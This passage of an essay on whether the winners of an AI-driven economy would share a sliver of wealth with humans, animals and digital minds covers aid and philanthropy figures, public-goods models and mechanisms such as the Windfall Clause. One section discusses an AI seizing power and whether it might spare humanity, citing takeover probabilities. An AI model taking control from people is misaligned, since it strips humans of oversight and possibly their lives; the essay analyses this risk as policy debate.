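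The difficulty comes partly from the number of digital minds and partly from how much each one could gain. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human and so fit thousands of years of experience into one. It might enjoy intense pleasure without growing bored, or have wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as that somebody press a certain red button at least once. The online response *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom's paper seems to conflate one mind that gains more than any human with many minds that gain more together. The difference matters for policy because limits on copying would control the number of minds but would not weaken the claim of a single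 mind that gains far more from each dollar than any human could.

If super-beneficiaries exist, humans could be the ones living on the small share. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: give everything to humans, give everything to super-beneficiaries, or give super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. By the formula above, 0.01% would give everyone alive today a $40,000 income once output reached about 26,000 times its 2026 level, or nearly fifteen doublings.

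A strict total utilitarian would still prefer to give humans nothing, because the same resources would produce more wellbeing among digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom defend the split as a compromise that hedges against moral error, respects the variety of moral views and reduces the risk of conflict. They compare humans in such a world to minorities that most people find acceptable to protect despite the high cost, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

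## Whether the winners would give, and what could bind them

### What the rich pay for now

Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) estimate in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* that ending extreme poverty would already take only roughly 0.3% of world output. Using household surveys from 23 countries where half the world's poor live, they estimate that cash payments of $170 billion a year would cut the poverty rate there from 12% to 1%. That is 5.5 times the amount by which poverty would shrink, because a real programme cannot tell exactly who is poor and by how much. Worldwide, the cost would be about $318 billion a year. Stanford Graduate School of Business notes that people spend seven times as much on alcoholic drinks.

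Donor governments gave $174.3 billion in aid in 2025, or 0.26% of their national income (OECD, 2026). This was 23.1% less than in 2024, the largest annual fall on record. The $318 billion would be about 0.47% of the same countries' income, well below the United Nations target of 0.7%, which only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded. Existing aid also pays for other things, such as supporting Ukraine and hosting refugees. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts that net aid will fall by another 6.9% in 2026 and reach 0.21% of income by 2028. The OECD attributes the cuts to policy choices, since aid would grow if governments kept giving the same percentage of their income.

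Private giving looks little more promising. Bostrom and colleagues reassure readers that their basic income would cost 5% of output, half the average rate at which the ten richest Americans give. They cite no source for that rate, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Buffett, Gates, and Bloomberg Give Largest Share of Wealth to Charity* (2017) may explain it. Warren Buffett had given 71% of his wealth since 2000 and Bill Gates 22%, which would make the average for ten people 9.3% even if the other eight gave nothing. The average is now lower. A table of lifetime giving from ProPakistani (2026) puts it at about 4.6%, or 1.6% without Buffett. These are also lifetime totals, whereas a basic income has to be paid every year. In 2018, the ten richest gave an average of 0.94% of their net worth, according to a calculation by the economist Gabriel Zucman reported in Business Insider.

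The lowest figures matter more than the average for a goal that depends on avoiding zero. Four of the ten (Elon Musk, Larry Page, Larry Ellison and Jensen Huang) have given less than half of one per cent. Two people with fortunes from the same company can also give very different amounts. MacKenzie Scott gave away $7.2 billion in 2025, while her former husband, Jeff Bezos, and his wife have given about $4.7 billion in their lifetimes, according to Fortune (2026). If one person ended up owning nearly everything, how much was given away would depend heavily on who that person was.

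The evidence on farm animals is mixed. People in richer countries generally eat more meat, most of it from intensive farms, but some of those countries have banned the harshest kinds of confinement. A European Union ban on barren battery cages for hens took full effect in 2012, and Californians voted in 2018 for minimum space requirements for hens, pigs and calves. But in 2022 the Swiss, among the richest people in the world, voted about 63% to 37% against a proposal to end factory farming. Rich electorates seem willing to pay for modest reforms long before they are willing to pay for an end to factory farming.

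One reply is that the case for epsilon-magnanimity concerns a world thousands of times richer than this one, and this has some force even if nobody becomes more generous. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, 2026) suggests that people today tend to give a fixed fraction of their resources, since they rarely give more when they learn that a charity achieves a lot per dollar. If the economy keeps growing, a fixed fraction of it will eventually cover any limited need. If the whole world gave 0.26% of its output, as donor governments did in 2025, it could fund a $40,000 income for everybody once output was about 1,000 times what it is now. But aid has recently fallen as a share of income, and donors spend much of what they give on causes other than poverty.

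### Why owners who care may still not pay

Selfishness is only part of the explanation. Forethought calls something a moral public good if many people want it to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. For example, everyone who cares about ending distant poverty benefits when somebody else pays for it, so each of them has a reason to wait.

Imagine 1,000 owners who each value a dollar spent on strangers at one cent of their own money. An owner who gives a dollar alone loses a dollar and gains a cent's worth of satisfaction, so none of them gives. If a tax takes one dollar from everybody, strangers receive $1,000. This is worth $10 to each owner, who comes out $9 ahead. In general, everyone gains from such a tax if

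N × m > 1

where N is the number of owners and m is the value each puts on a dollar for strangers, as a fraction of a dollar of their own. With only 50 owners, the same tax would bring each of them 50 cents' worth of satisfaction for a dollar, and all of them would vote against it.

Even an owner who votes for the tax would prefer to escape it, because the other 999 dollars would still be worth $9.99 to them. This makes voluntary agreements fragile. Under a contract that takes effect only if all 1,000 sign, one stubborn or careless person can block it. Forethought also models a contract that needs 90% of them. If it takes effect, every owner gains $9 of satisfaction, but only those who signed pay $1. In the equilibrium where everyone signs with the same probability, that probability is about 89.5%, and the contract takes effect only about a third of the time.

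Forethought considers several ways around this. A contract could pay signatories a little if it fails, but people would still hope others will make it succeed without them. Matching donations requires outside money. Social pressure may work among hundreds or thousands of people but probably not among millions. Advanced technology could make the problem worse, since people might alter their own minds to stop caring about strangers and so avoid being asked to pay.

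Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely and keeping governments that can tax. Under taxation, unlike in voluntary deals, people must pay for things they do not value, and a majority can refuse to fund what a minority cares about. Another remedy is evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that your choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. Someone who accepts this has a reason to fund shared goods without a tax, because keeping the money would suggest that those other agents are keeping theirs. But this argument will persuade only people who accept an unusual theory of decision-making and believe that enough such agents exist.

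### Whether extreme wealth removes the problem

Growing wealth could make a tax unnecessary, because owners would get less from each extra dollar as they became richer. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. An owner who now values a dollar for strangers at one cent would value it as highly as a dollar of their own after becoming 100 times richer. Beyond that point, they would start to give voluntarily, as long as strangers still needed the money. But an owner who wants ever more shrines, and values each additional shrine as much as the last, would still value a dollar for strangers at one cent.

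One owner might also be rich enough to pay for everything. Then nobody needs the others' money, but each may still leave the job to somebody else. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose paying for the floor costs an owner c, its existence is worth b to each of N owners, and b is larger than c. If they cannot consult one another and all follow the same strategy, the chance that nobody pays is

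(c / b)^(N / (N − 1))

With 1,000 owners, this risk is about 50% if the floor costs half of what it is worth to each of them, and about 0.1% if it costs a thousandth. Extreme wealth lowers the risk a good deal because it makes c tiny for people whose other wants are nearly satisfied. The owners could also talk to one another, which should lower it further. For owners like these, free-riding is mostly a problem in the years before their wealth becomes extreme, when poor people could still die waiting.

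### Many owners or one

Bostrom and colleagues describe two routes to an epsilon-magnanimous future, one through many actors and the other through a single actor who cares a little. The routes differ most in the risk that nobody in power cares about a given value. If any given actor has a 90% chance of caring at least slightly about some value, there is a 10% chance that a single ruler won't care about it at all. With ten actors whose views are independent, the chance that none of them cares is one in ten billion (0.1^10). Real actors are more alike than that, especially if they all founded AI companies in the same city, but even a few different outlooks reduce the risk considerably.

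Forethought finds that when people's wants have diminishing returns, spreading power and wealth among many owners who don't coordinate usually leads to less spending on shared goods than leaving the same total wealth with one ruler. The ruler has plenty left after satisfying one person's private wants, whereas thousands of owners each satisfy their own first. Many owners who do coordinate spend the most in the main models Forethought tried. But if each person wants a fixed amount for themselves and cares very little about anyone else, the ruler may spend more than even a coordinated group, again because only one person's wants come first.

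When wants are linear, a ruler has no such advantage. In one of Forethought's examples, ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each values their private projects five billion times as much as the shared good. They spend $99 trillion on the shared good if they coordinate and nothing if they don't. A single ruler with the same values would also spend nothing on it.

No government could tax a dominant actor that did not care about others at all, and nobody else would have much to offer it in trade. This is a strong reason to prefer many owners, provided they can tax themselves.

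### An AI that cares a little

The dominant actor might be an AI. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, argued in online exchanges in 2022 and 2023 that an AI that seized power might still let humans live, because sparing them could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. People care slightly about many weaker creatures, and an AI trained on human writing might also care slightly about humans. Christiano did not find this very comforting. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%.

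Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect no such mercy. In a 2024 essay on why superintelligences would not spare Earth a little sunlight, Yudkowsky observed that less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. He compared asking for that share to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would not miss the money, but that does not mean he would hand it over. Soares argued that even an AI that cared slightly might care about the wrong thing. For example, it might prefer creating altered humans who are easier to please over letting existing humans live as they wish.

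Yudkowsky's comparison to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 only partly supports his argument. A billionaire has good reason to ignore any one such request because millions of strangers could make the same one, whereas humanity would be making a single request. Soares's objection that a tiny amount of concern helps only if it is for people as they are is harder to answer. The AI may also risk more than lost sunlight by sparing humans, because they might build a rival AI. Both sides agree that the AI would have enough resources to be kind, so they mostly disagree about what goals training would give it. A tax or a contract could do little to change those goals once the AI had taken power.

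### What could turn the goal into an obligation

Where the law sets a minimum, many rich institutions give little more. American private foundations must normally pay out 5% of their assets a year. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) found a median payout of 5.1% in 2024 among the 144 foundations with more than $1 billion. Collins and colleagues campaign for higher payouts and regard this as a failure, but it is encouraging for anyone who only wants to secure a minimum. They also report that the Lilly Endowment, now the largest foundation, paid out just 3% that year, so even a legal minimum needs enforcement.

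The proposal closest to epsilon-magnanimity is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020. An AI firm would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded a very high level, such as 1% of world output. A firm that owed a fifth of its profits above that level would pay about $250 billion a year if it earned profits equal to 2% of today's world output, which is nearly enough to end extreme poverty. Signing costs a firm little while such profits seem unlikely, and it may win the firm goodwill.

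OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it removed the cap and instead gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a stake of about 26%. The foundation became very rich on paper, but it gave up a claim on nearly all of the profit in the extreme case the Windfall Clause covers.

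In Bostrom's later proposal, Open Global Investment (2025), private companies would develop advanced AI under government rules, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Anthropic's recent stock market listing, mentioned in Rattner's *Buffett, Huang and the Billionaire Era* (2026), is a step in this direction. But a right to buy shares is worth little to people without savings. Rattner also notes that, by some measures, the richest 0.01% of Americans held a record 12.1% of the country's wealth last year. A girl in an Azerbaijani village would benefit only if her government or a donor bought shares for her.

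A public wealth fund could hold shares for people who cannot afford them. Alaska's fund, built from oil revenue, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. National funds also tend to serve their own citizens, so an American fund for AI wealth would probably pay nothing to people in other countries.

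Personal pledges are easier to obtain but much weaker. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. A Nobel economist challenged Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, to donate his entire fortune by 2036, and Musk replied that he would "do something along these lines", Fortune reported in July 2026. Even a sincere promise can take many years to carry out. Buffett pledged his fortune in 2010 and died in December 2026 more than twice as rich, according to Fowler (2026), in *The Myth of the Generous Billionaire*. The money goes to four foundations that his children run, and they have until the end of 2034 to distribute it.

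| | Who must pay | Trigger | Who receives it | Nonhuman beings | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Firms that sign | Profits above a set share of world output | Humanity in general | Not by default | Courts, as a contract |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation | Decisions by its board | Causes that fit its mission to benefit humanity | Not by default | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
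| Open Global Investment | AI companies | Dividends, or a rise in the share price | Shareholders | Only if shareholders care | Shareholders, regulators and courts |
| Public wealth fund | The state | A formula or yearly budget | Usually residents | No | Voters, and courts if the law grants a right |
| Personal pledge | Nobody, unless the donor signs a contract | The donor's choice | Whomever the donor chooses | If the donor chooses | Usually nobody |

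None of these arrangements guarantees anything for animals or digital minds. A windfall contract could name them as beneficiaries, but someone would have to insist on it while the terms were still being negotiated.

Enforcement is most doubtful when the money would matter most. A firm that earned several per cent of world output could move its profits to an affiliate, lobby to change the law or, with a superintelligence at its disposal, defy the courts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress becomes explosive. Shares that outsiders already own are somewhat safer than a promise of later payment, because the winner would have to take them rather than just fail to pay. But they still depend on a state or group of rivals strong enough to make the winner respect them.
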